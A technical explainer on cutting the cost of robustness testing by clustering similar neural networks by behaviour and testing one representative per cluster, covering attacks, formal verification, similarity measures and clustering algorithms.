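# Choosing a few representative neural networks from a large family for costly robustness tests

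## Families of similar networks and the cost of testing them

A neural network uses numerical weights learned in training to turn an input, such as a photograph or a written question, into an output. A network that does well on ordinary inputs may still fail on slightly altered ones. For example, a change too faint for a person to notice can lead an image classifier to the wrong label. Robustness tests are costly checks of how a network behaves when something disturbs its inputs or an attacker chooses them. Developers can usually afford to test a single network, but they often have dozens or thousands of similar ones and may be unable to test them all.

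One way around this is to test a few of the networks and apply the results to the rest. Suppose a company has 200 versions of a network that reads traffic signs. Its engineers quickly run all 200 on the same thousand ordinary photographs and group the versions that give nearly the same answers. They then pick one version from each group and run the slow robustness test only on that one. If it keeps giving the right label on 60% of the test images however they are disturbed within the set limits, the engineers record 60% for every other version in its group.

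The 200 versions are a family, and each version is a member. The thousand photographs are probe inputs. A group of members that behave alike is a cluster, and the member that is given the costly test is the cluster's representative. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) follows much the same steps with mutants, which are copies of a trained network that each have a small deliberate change. But it groups the mutants by the location and content of the change, not by their answers.

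### Where families come from

Here, a family is a set of networks built for the same task that differ in training run, architecture, weights, fine-tuning or configuration. The simplest way to get one is to train the same design several times. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so it produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten such networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

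Automated searches for good designs produce much larger families. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, used an existing catalogue in which every design repeats one small building block. The block has six connections, each of which can carry any of five operations, giving 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations. Many of these are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct designs. Each design was trained separately on each of three image collections, for a total of 19,398 networks. In high-energy physics, Boldyrev, Shevelev and Ratnikov (2025), in *Robust Model Selection for Deep Learning*, analysed 6,912 designs and trained more than 40,000 networks. By "robustness" they mean that a network's error varies little when the training sample and the starting weights change, so their work illustrates how large a family can get but does not cover attacks.

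Developers also fine-tune trained networks by training them further on narrower material, and each resulting version is a new member of the family. A new version of a language model doesn't even require further training. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, count models as separate systems if they differ at all in weights, generation settings or surrounding software. One of their two populations contains 82 models from 24 providers. The other is a single model under 100 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The 100 versions have identical weights, while the 82 models may share little beyond a general purpose, so a method that works on one population shouldn't be expected to work equally well on the other.

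### Attack and verification

One of the two main ways to test robustness is an attack, which searches for a failure. For an image classifier, the tester sets a budget, ε, which is the most that any one pixel may change, and then looks for an altered image within that budget that the network labels wrongly. Jung and colleagues used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method, which needs the least computing, finds whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes 40 smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. It finds more failures but needs more computing. The third attack is a variant of projected gradient descent that shortens its steps as it goes. The fourth, Square Attack, has no access to the network's gradients and tries up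 to 5,000 random changes per image.

When an attack fails, the tester knows only that this particular search found nothing. Jung and colleagues also found that the ranking of the designs changed from one attack to another, so which member appears most robust can depend on the attack the tester runs.

To attack a language model, the attacker writes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model fails to refuse. Helm and colleagues used 2,622 prompts in twelve categories, eleven of them harmful. Testing 82 models on these prompts means collecting and judging about 215,000 answers, and each new system prompt or fine-tuned version adds another 2,622.

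Formal verification aims at a proof that no failure exists within set limits. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, give the general form of the question: is there an input that satisfies one condition and whose output satisfies another? To check robustness around an image *x*, the tester makes the first condition "within ε of *x*" and the second "labelled differently from *x*". If the verifier finds such an input, the network has failed. If the verifier shows that there is none, the network *N* is robust around that image:

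$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x') = N(x)$$

In practice, a third possible outcome is that time runs out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines each problem in the contest as a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A proof covers only one network, one image, and one kind and size of disturbance, so a tilted photograph or a slightly larger ε needs a new proof.

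Testers score a whole network by repeating the check over many images and computing robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed disturbance. An attack tends to overestimate robust accuracy because it can miss failures, while a verifier that counts unfinished cases as unproven may underestimate it. Several of the contest's tools run a quick attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack finds no failure.

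Verification is slow because most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of units that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For one fixed image, each unit is either on or off. Across all the images within ε, some units could be either, and an exact verifier may have to consider the combinations. Thirty undecided units have more than a billion. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the difficulty as exponential in the number of such units. They distinguish complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time, from incomplete ones, which use a faster, looser calculation and therefore sometimes fail to prove robustness that exists. Amir and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

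Good tools rule out most combinations early, and they have improved a lot. Ladner and colleagues include a trial of the contest's winning tool on six image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 problems (5%) unsolved. The rate ranged from 1.3% for the easiest network to 14.3% for the hardest, so members of a family can differ in how long they take to test as well as in how they score. The largest network size listed in the contest report is 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the smallest model in Helm and colleagues' population has about a billion, so in practice a robustness test for language models means an attack.

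### What it costs to test every member

The bill for verifying a whole family is the number of members times the number of test inputs times the time per input. Take 200 networks, 100 inputs and 10 minutes for each input:

200 × 100 × 10 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 139 days of computing.

By the same calculation, testing 10 representatives instead of all 200 networks would take 10,000 minutes, or about 7 days. Comparing the networks adds little time, since running all 200 on 1,000 probe inputs takes 33 minutes if each network needs a hundredth of a second per input. More machines would shorten the wait for either 10 or 200 tests, but the owner would still pay for the same total machine hours.

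Ten minutes per query is a reasonable estimate for small networks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, verified 31 MNIST networks on 100 images each, which took 1,380 hours of processor time, or about 27 minutes per image. Another 27 networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, took 558 hours on graphics processors, or about 12 minutes per image. König allowed each query up to an hour, and the queries that reached this limit raise the averages considerably. A shorter limit saves money but leaves more queries undecided. Le and Cao stopped each query at five minutes but still used only ten seeds and a single design, citing the expense of verification.

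Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 of their small classifier designs, although they tried fewer budgets with the slower attacks than with the one-step attack. An evaluator who can attack every network has little reason to rely on representatives. The case for representatives is stronger when the test is a proof, or when the members are large language models that change every few weeks.

Developers already know a network's size and ordinary accuracy, but neither can replace a robustness test. Jung and colleagues found that mean robust accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41% among designs with the same number of parameters. Le and Cao stopped training each of ten MNIST networks once it reached 99.4% accuracy, and the final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, however, the verifier could prove robustness on 54.3% of images on average, with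 a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

### What the subset is for

Whether a subset is representative depends on what the evaluator wants to use it for, such as estimating the family's average score, estimating each member's score, or finding the best or worst member. A subset that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Suppose a family of 200 networks falls into clusters of 150, 45 and 5, whose representatives have robust accuracies of 60%, 50% and 20%. To estimate the family's average, the evaluator weights each result by the size of its cluster and gets about 57%. Leaving out the cluster of five would change this estimate by about one point, so an evaluator short of money could reasonably skip it. An evaluator looking for the worst member would still need to test that cluster, because the worst member is most likely there.

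Researchers who compare training recipes mostly need the average and some idea of the spread. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that claimed better certified robustness, and none of them reported confidence intervals. The largest claimed gain was 9.85 points, well within the variation Le and Cao got on MNIST by changing the seed.

Predicting each member's score is harder than estimating an average, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If half of the 150 members in the large cluster score 50% and half score 70%, the representative's 60% matches the average exactly but is ten points off for every member except the representative. Helm and colleagues attempt this kind of prediction when they estimate the attack success rate of a model that nobody has yet evaluated in full.

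A developer who wants to deploy only the most robust network can ignore the weak clusters and run the remaining tests inside the strong one, where 149 untested members are tied with the representative because they were all assigned its result of 60%. König's method for finding the most robust network drops a network from the comparison once others do better, so it doesn't establish how robust the dropped networks are.

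The worst member matters when all of the networks will be used, or when an attacker can choose which one to attack. Copying the representative's score to the rest of its cluster is most dangerous when the evaluator needs to find that worst member. A single member at 5% in the cluster of 150 would lower the family's average by about a quarter of a point, and the evaluator would record its score as 60% unless it happened to be the representative. The difference between the best and worst of Le and Cao's seeds reached 83 points.

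### Practices that are easy to confuse with this one

Much of the research on reducing the work of testing also uses the terms "cluster" and "representative", but for things other than networks. Some of it reduces the work on test inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen group images that a single network processes in similar ways and verify each group together, which in their best case cut the analysis from 24 hours to 6. Helm and colleagues mention methods that shorten the list of prompts for a language model and consider them complementary to their own. Choosing both representative networks and representative inputs multiplies the savings. Testing ten networks on 25 well-chosen inputs, at 10 minutes per network and input, would take under two days, but the evaluator would then depend on two approximations.

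Other work simplifies the inside of one network. *DeepAbstract* (2020) describes a procedure that clusters the neurons in a layer, keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each cluster, and deletes the others after transferring their outgoing connections to it. This gives a verifier a smaller network to check, but the representatives are neurons rather than networks. Lyons and Ghanbari study both clustering neurons, to create fewer mutants, and clustering the mutants, to test fewer of them. Only the second method chooses representative networks.

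Ensemble pruning also selects a few networks from a larger set. An ensemble is a set of networks that classify each input jointly, usually by averaging their outputs, and pruning means training more networks than necessary and keeping the ones that work best together. Amir and colleagues trained ten networks and kept five. They used a verifier to find pairs of networks that the same disturbed image could fool, and they replaced networks that often shared failures with others. Because the goal is an ensemble whose members make different mistakes, a network that resembles many others is a poor choice, whereas in representative testing that resemblance is the reason to choose it. The robustness of the networks that Amir and colleagues left out no longer mattered to the ensemble, but an evaluator who tests representatives still needs a result for the networks left out, because they may well be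 used.

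## Measuring whether two networks behave alike

To group the networks in a family, an evaluator needs the behavioural distance between each pair, which measures how differently the two respond to the same probe inputs. The simplest version is the share of probe inputs that the two networks label differently. For the 200 traffic-sign networks, a computer can compare the stored labels of all 19,900 pairs in seconds.

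*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of similarity measures and divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare activations, the numbers that a network's inner units produce as it computes an output. Evaluators can also compare weights directly. Their choice depends partly on which of these they can access.

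| Measure | What it compares | Access needed | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Labels on each probe input | Labels | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, corrected for how often each network uses each one | Labels | No |
| Error consistency | Which inputs each network gets wrong | Labels | Yes |
| CAPA | Probabilities of each answer, corrected for accuracy | Probabilities | Yes |
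| Probability distance | Probabilities of each label | Probabilities | No |
| Centred kernel alignment | Activations in a chosen layer | Internals | No |
| Weight distance | Weights, one by one | Weights, same architecture | No |
| Attack transfer | Whether inputs that fool one network fool the other | Usually gradients | Yes |

### Disagreement and accuracy

For networks *f* and *g* and probe inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, the disagreement rate is

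$$d(f,g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. It works even for a network that the evaluator can only query over the internet.

Comparing accuracies is no substitute for this, because two equally accurate networks may behave almost identically or quite differently. Suppose two networks each label 95% of 1,000 photographs correctly, so each makes 50 errors. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 50 photographs, they never disagree. If their errors fall on entirely separate photographs, they disagree on 100 of them, or 10%. In general, two networks with accuracies *a* and *b* have a disagreement rate in the range

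$$|a-b|\;\le\; d\;\le\;(1-a)+(1-b)$$

with a ceiling of 100%. The lower limit holds because the more accurate network must be right on at least |*a* − *b*| of the inputs that the other gets wrong. The upper limit holds because two networks that are both right give the same label, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. If the errors of two 95% networks were statistically independent, exactly one network would be right on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of inputs, which is already close to the maximum.

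The range of possible disagreement rates depends on the networks' accuracy. A rate of 2% is low for two networks with 95% accuracy, but it is the highest possible rate for two networks with 99% accuracy. One correction in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues subtracts the minimum possible disagreement and divides by the width of the range, which gives 0.2 for the 95% pair and 1 for the 99% pair.

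Very accurate networks rarely disagree on ordinary test images, which leaves few differences to measure. Le and Cao's MNIST networks were about 99.4% accurate, so any two could disagree on at most about 12 of these images in 1,000, even though their provable robustness varied widely.

Small distances between pairs can also add up across a group. If 50 networks each depart from the common answer on a different 1% of the probe inputs, any two of them disagree on only 2%, but all 50 agree on just half. Klabunde and colleagues include a measure of this called ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least one pair disagrees.

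### Correcting for chance

Two networks may agree often only because they both favour the same label. Suppose two networks look for damaged signs and each flags 5% of photographs at random. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the photographs although their choices are unrelated. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c q_c\,q'_c$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *q<sub>c</sub>* and *q′<sub>c</sub>* are the shares of inputs that the two networks label *c*. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two damage detectors have a kappa of 0.

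However, kappa doesn't correct for accuracy. With ten equally common labels, the chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* is about 10%. Two networks that are 95% accurate and never err on the same photograph agree on 90%, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.89. This kappa is high enough to suggest close similarity, but the networks agree only on photographs that both label correctly.

Error consistency deals with this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds its own measure on this older one. Error consistency has the same form as kappa, but the observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and the chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the value for networks with accuracies *a* and *b* and independent errors. The two networks above are both right on 90% of the photographs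 and never both wrong, while independent errors would give an agreement of 90.5%. Their error consistency is therefore −0.05, whereas two networks that err on exactly the same photographs score 1.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores confidence. Goel and colleagues therefore propose chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which they define for language models answering multiple-choice questions:

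$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},\qquad c_{obs}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) are those that the two models give to option *o* of question *x*. If each model drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, *c<sub>obs</sub>* would be the chance that they picked the same option. The chance for two unrelated models of the same quality is

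$$c_{exp}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{1}{n_x-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *n<sub>x</sub>* is the number of options. The final factor comes from spreading the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

CAPA is awkward to use for clustering because it can give two identical models a score of 0, the score for unrelated models. If both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, *c<sub>obs</sub>* and *c<sub>exp</sub>* both equal 0.58, so CAPA is 0. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning probability 1 to each model's preferred option and 0 to the rest, as Goel and colleagues suggest for models whose probabilities are unavailable. Identical models that make at least one error then score 1, but this discards the information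 about confidence.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how much the errors of 130 language models overlapped with those of similarly accurate models from other developers. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that two strong models behave very differently just because different companies built them. CAPA doesn't work on free text, such as the answers in a jailbreak test. For free text, Helm and colleagues compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of each answer.

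### Distance between probabilities

An image classifier usually computes a probability for every label and reports the most probable one. Goel and colleagues illustrate how comparing only the reported labels loses information. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the networks report different labels even though their probabilities are nearly the same. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in one network and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other, both report the same label, although a slight disturbance seems much more likely to change the second network's label.

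A simple distance adds up the differences in probability over all labels, halves the sum and averages it over the probe inputs:

$$d_{prob}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c |p_{i,c}-q_{i,c}|$$

It is 0.02 for the pair that disagrees and 0.48 for the pair that agrees. A common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average, *m<sub>i</sub>* = (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *q<sub>i</sub>*)/2:

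$$JSD=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[KL(p_i\|m_i)+KL(q_i\|m_i)\big],\qquad KL(p\|m)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{m_c}$$

It puts more weight on cases where one network gives a label a small probability and the other gives it practically none.

Probabilities differ even when labels match, so they are most useful for comparing accurate networks that rarely disagree on labels. But some differences in probability don't affect robustness. Developers often rescale a network's confidence after training without changing how it ranks the labels. The rescaled copy gives the same label as the original on every input, disturbed or not, so the two have the same robust accuracy, even though the distance between their probabilities can be large.

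### Activations and weights

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations. The evaluator picks a layer in each network and records its activations for the same *N* probe inputs. Comparing them unit by unit would be meaningless, since the seventh unit in one network has no particular relation to the seventh in another, and the layers may differ in size. The evaluator instead makes a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If two photographs of stop signs produce similar activations in both networks, for example, that counts towards the similarity of the networks. With *S* and *S′* as the two tables,

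$$CKA=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(SHS'H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(SHSH)\;\mathrm{tr}(S'HS'H)}},\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}$$

The matrix *H* subtracts the averages from the rows and columns, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The result ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the centred tables match apart from scale.

CKA depends on which layer the evaluator chooses, and Klabunde and colleagues point to work recommending a corrected estimate, especially when there are fewer probe inputs than units. A larger problem is that networks can give the same outputs with different activations, or different outputs with similar activations. If two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. Klabunde and colleagues also collected published tests of representational measures and found that none was generally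 best. Since robustness tests score outputs, an evaluator who can compare outputs has little reason to rely on CKA alone.

The usual distance between weights is the Euclidean one, which treats each network as a long list of weights θ:

$$d_{weights}=\sqrt{\sum_j(\theta_j-\theta'_j)^2}$$

Weight distance requires no probe inputs, but both networks must have the same architecture. Even then it can mislead, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes but may produce a large weight distance. Conversely, a change to a few important weights can alter many answers. The 100 versions in Helm and colleagues' population that differ only in their system prompts have a weight distance of zero, even if their answers differ.

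Weight distance makes more sense for mutants and lightly fine-tuned versions of the same trained network, because their units still correspond. Researchers have also tried a Fourier-based distance for altered copies of one network.

### Similarity by attack transfer

An image altered to fool one network often fools others, an effect researchers call transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) dates the first study of this effect to 2014 and notes that the field still needs consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

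Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use transfer to measure similarity. They take the images that networks *A* and *B* both label correctly, attack each network separately, and run each network on the images made to fool the other. Their score is the logarithm of the percentage of these trials in which the attack carries over:

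$$SAT(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{A(x_B)\neq y\}+\mathbb{1}\{B(x_A)\neq y\}\big]\Big\}$$

*X<sub>AB</sub>* is the set of shared correct images, *y* is the true label, and *x<sub>A</sub>* and *x<sub>B</sub>* are the versions of image *x* made to fool *A* and *B*. The small constant ε<sub>s</sub> avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If there are 4,000 images, and those made for *A* fool *B* 800 times while those made for *B* fool *A* 1,200 times, the transfer rate is 2,000 out of 8,000, or 25%, and the score is log 25 = 3.2. The maximum score is log 100 = 4.6. Averaging the two directions hides any imbalance, so a pair with rates of 45% and 5% would get the same score.

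The reasoning is that an attack pushes an image just over the boundary where the target network's label changes. If the other network's boundary is nearby, the image is likely to cross it too. Disagreement on ordinary photographs shows only whether the two networks' labels match at those exact points, while transfer gives some indication of whether they also match nearby.

In earlier work, Hwang and colleagues applied the measure to 69 classifiers with designs published by 2022, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. All 69 had accuracies between 79% and 83%, so accuracy could explain little of the variation between them. They attacked 5,000 images using 50 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its full range. On eight of the networks, similarity scores from this attack correlated at 0.98 with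 scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

Hwang and colleagues then grouped the networks by spectral clustering, which links pairs of networks more strongly the more similar they are. The method uses the main patterns in these links to give each network a short list of coordinates, then groups networks whose coordinates are close. The team set the number of groups to ten in advance, and the groups had between 4 and 12 members.

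To find out what the groups had in common, the researchers described each network by 13 design features and trained a regression model to predict how similar two networks were from the features on which they differed. They then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network mattered most. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, tended to group apart from transformers, which typically divide the image into patches and combine information between them. The design of the first layer also had a strong effect. One group contained five transformer-type networks and two of another type, all of which cut the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, while a transformer with 32-by-32 patches fell into a different group. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, convolutional networks of the same design with 50 and 101 layers,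 were in the same group.

Retraining a network from a different seed made much less difference than changing its design. Hwang and colleagues trained 21 copies of ResNet-50 and 16 copies of a small transformer from different seeds. Their average scores, converted back from logarithms, correspond to a transfer rate of nearly 70% between copies of the same design, compared with about 15% between the 69 designs. Changing the training method, for instance by altering the training images differently, lowered the rate within one design to about 26% for ResNet-50 and 31% for the transformer.

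A family that differs only in seed would therefore look like one tight cluster by this measure, although Le and Cao found that much smaller networks differing only in seed can vary greatly in provable robustness. The ten groups show which networks share weaknesses, but not whether similar networks are equally robust. The attack succeeded almost every time on the network it targeted, so all 69 networks had close to zero accuracy under it, and there was hardly any difference in robust accuracy to predict.

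### What the closer measure costs

Measuring attack transfer is closer to a robustness test than measuring disagreement on ordinary photographs, but it takes far more computing. Attacking 69 networks on 5,000 images in 50 steps takes about 17 million steps, and running each network on the images made to attack the other 68 takes another 23 million passes. Labelling the 5,000 ordinary images with all 69 networks takes only 345,000 passes. If a step takes about as much computing as a pass, attack transfer needs more than a hundred times as much in total.

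Attacking every network in the family also measures its accuracy under that attack, so attack transfer can save time only when the final test takes much longer than the attack, as formal verification does. Verifying the 200 networks on the 100 images would take 139 days. At a hundredth of a second per attack step or cross-check pass, the attacks would take about 3 hours and the cross-checks about 11.

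To reduce computation when a new network joins a family that the evaluator has already compared, Hwang and colleagues suggest attacking only the new network and running the existing ones on the resulting images. Scores from this one-sided version correlated at 0.82 with those from the full version. ModelDiff, another measure in Klabunde and colleagues' survey, also uses images made to fool only one network of a pair. It records how far each network's probabilities move between the original and altered images, then compares the two patterns of movement. An evaluator could also attack a few members and run the whole family on the resulting images. The distances would then depend on which members were attacked, and the evaluator could miss a weakness that none of those members had.

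Hwang and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, with networks trained to resist attacks. Their measure assumes that an attack succeeds on the network it was designed for. If it fails there, its failure on a second network is weak evidence that the two differ, since the attack may have been too weak to work on either. This limits the measure's use for families hardened against attacks, which are often the ones that most need a costly robustness test.

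### Choosing the probe inputs

Any output-based distance can change with the probe inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may look similar only because the inputs are easy to classify, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many inputs to use, where to get them and whether to perturb them.

The number of inputs matters because a disagreement rate is estimated from a sample. If two networks disagree on 2% of all the inputs they might receive, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure between about 1.1% and 2.9%. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. For 200 networks at a hundredth of a second per input, the larger sample takes under 6 hours instead of 33 minutes, which is still very little compared with months of verification. Measured attack transfer rates also vary less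 with more images. Hwang and colleagues measured one pair of networks on ten different samples, and the standard deviation of the transfer rate fell from 1.88 points with 500 images to 0.77 with 5,000.

A random sample can miss rare differences. If two networks differ on only one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such input, and the networks then look identical. Adding easy photographs does little to help, because an input on which all the members agree lowers every disagreement rate by the same proportion and leaves the order of the distances unchanged. The evaluator should look for inputs on which some members differ. Disagreement and probability distances don't require true labels, so the evaluator can search for these inputs by running the family on a large stock of unlabelled photographs from the place where the networks will work. Training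 images are a poor choice, since networks often label nearly all of them correctly.

Disturbed inputs are a compromise between ordinary photographs and attacks. An evaluator can add noise, blur the image or change its brightness with very little computation, then run every network on the result. The disturbance should resemble the one in the robustness test. Two networks might disagree on half of all upside-down photographs and still respond identically to every change within a small ε, so upside-down probes would separate networks that the robustness test would not. Random noise within ε is closer to the test, but an attack searches for the worst change in that range, which random noise will seldom produce.

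The same choice arises with language models. Two versions of a model may answer every arithmetic question alike but differ in which harmful requests they refuse, and this difference shows up only if the probes include such requests. But using the full set of jailbreak prompts as probes would mean running the whole robustness test on every model, which choosing representatives was meant to avoid. The evaluator can instead mix a small sample of those prompts with ordinary requests. With 100 prompts, comparing Helm and colleagues' 82 models would take 8,200 answers instead of about 215,000.

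## Forming clusters and choosing a representative

Once the evaluator has a behavioural distance for every pair of networks, a clustering algorithm can use those distances to group the networks. Researchers have proposed hundreds of clustering algorithms, and Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020) point out in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* that no definition of a cluster is generally accepted. For robustness tests, an important difference between the algorithms is how they treat a network that resembles no other.

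In an invented example, the evaluator runs a family of eight networks, N0, N1, N2, N10, N11, N12, N13 and N18, on 100 probe inputs. A network's number is how many probes it labels differently from N0, counting from the first probe, so N10 differs from N0 on the first 10 probes and N11 on the first 11. When two networks both differ from N0 on a probe, they give it the same label. The distance between any two networks is therefore the difference between their numbers. For example, N10 and N12 disagree on 2 probes, and N2 and N10 disagree on 8.

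The evaluator doesn't know the robust accuracies, which only the costly test would reveal:

| Network | N0 | N1 | N2 | N10 | N11 | N12 | N13 | N18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 70 | 71 | 69 | 62 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 20 |

The mean is 59.5% and the minimum is 20%. N18 is an outlier, 5 probes from its nearest neighbour, and is by far the weakest network in this example. In a real family, an outlier could just as well be the strongest.

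### Smallest total distance

In k-medoids clustering, the evaluator sets the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm looks for the *k* members that make the total distance from each network to its cluster's medoid as small as possible:

$$TD=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j} d(x,m_j)$$

Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is a cluster and *m<sub>j</sub>* is its medoid. A medoid is always a member of the family, so the evaluator can test it, and k-medoids works with any distance, including one based on attack transfer. The better-known k-means algorithm describes each cluster by the average position of its members. Computing that average requires coordinates as well as distances, and the result usually doesn't correspond to a network anyone can test.

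Trying every set of medoids soon becomes impractical, since there are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose 10 networks from 200. The usual algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids, builds a reasonable set and then improves it. It begins with the network that has the smallest total distance to all the others. In the example, N10 and N11 tie at 41, so suppose it picks N10. For *k* = 2, it then adds the network that lowers the total most, which is N1. The total falls to 16.

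Next, the algorithm tries exchanging each medoid for each of the other networks. Of the 12 exchanges, the best replaces N10 with N12, which gives a total of 12. No further exchange helps, so the algorithm stops with N1 and N12 as medoids. Schubert and Rousseeuw note that this procedure can stop at a set that no single exchange improves, even though a better set exists. In this example, there is no better set.

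The evaluator now tests N1 and N12, which score 71% and 63%. N0 and N2 get a copy of the first result, and N10, N11, N13 and N18 get a copy of the second. The estimated mean is

(3 × 71 + 5 × 63) / 8 = 66.0%,

which is 6.5 points too high. The estimated minimum is 63%, when the true one is 20%. N18 accounts for half of the total distance, but moving the medoid towards it would add more distance for the rest of the cluster than it would save. N12's distances to the other members are 2, 1, 1 and 6, which add up to 10, while N13 is closer to N18 but has a total of 11.

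With *k* = 3, the best total is 6, and N18 forms its own cluster. The medoids are N1, N18 and either N11 or N12, which tie. If the evaluator keeps N12, the additional test removes nearly all of the error, giving an estimated mean of 60.6% and an estimated minimum of 20%, which is correct.

### Merging the closest groups

Agglomerative clustering lets the evaluator choose *k* after the algorithm has run. Every network begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, which the evaluator can cut at the level that gives *k* clusters.

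The algorithm needs a rule for measuring the distance between clusters to decide which are closest. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean. In the example, all three rules first form the clusters N0 to N2 and N10 to N13, then add N18 to the second cluster, and finally merge everything. But N18 joins at a distance of 5 under single linkage, 6.5 under average linkage and 8 under complete linkage. If the evaluator stops merging at a distance of 6, single linkage puts N18 with N10 to N13, while the other two rules leave it in its own cluster.

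Complete linkage is the safest of the three linkage methods for copying a representative's results to the rest of its cluster. If merging stops at a distance of 6, no two networks in a cluster disagree on more than 6 probes, so the limit holds for any choice of representative. Single linkage has no such limit, because it can form long chains. If each of 20 networks disagrees with the next on one new probe, single linkage puts all 20 in one cluster at a distance of 1, even though the first and last disagree on 19 probes.

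Hierarchical clustering doesn't choose representatives, so the evaluator has to pick a member of each cluster afterwards, usually the medoid. Cutting the tree one level lower splits a single cluster and leaves the others unchanged, so an evaluator who can afford an eleventh test can keep using most or all of the first ten results. With k-medoids, going from ten to eleven clusters may change several medoids, and some of the networks already tested may no longer be representatives.

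### Smallest worst distance

A small total distance can hide one very poorly represented network. The k-centre problem addresses this by minimising the largest distance from any network to its nearest representative, which is the largest cluster radius:

$$R=\max_x\;\min_j\; d(x,m_j)$$

With two representatives, the smallest possible *R* in the example is 5. Testing N13 and any one of N0, N1 and N2 achieves this. N13 replaces N12 because N13 is one probe closer to N18.

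Finding the best solution is NP-hard, but a simple procedure called farthest-first selection comes reasonably close. Gonzalez (1985) described it in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* and proved a limit on how far its result can be from the best. The evaluator picks any network as the first representative, then repeatedly adds the network that is farthest from its nearest existing representative. The evaluator then assigns every other network to the cluster of its nearest representative.

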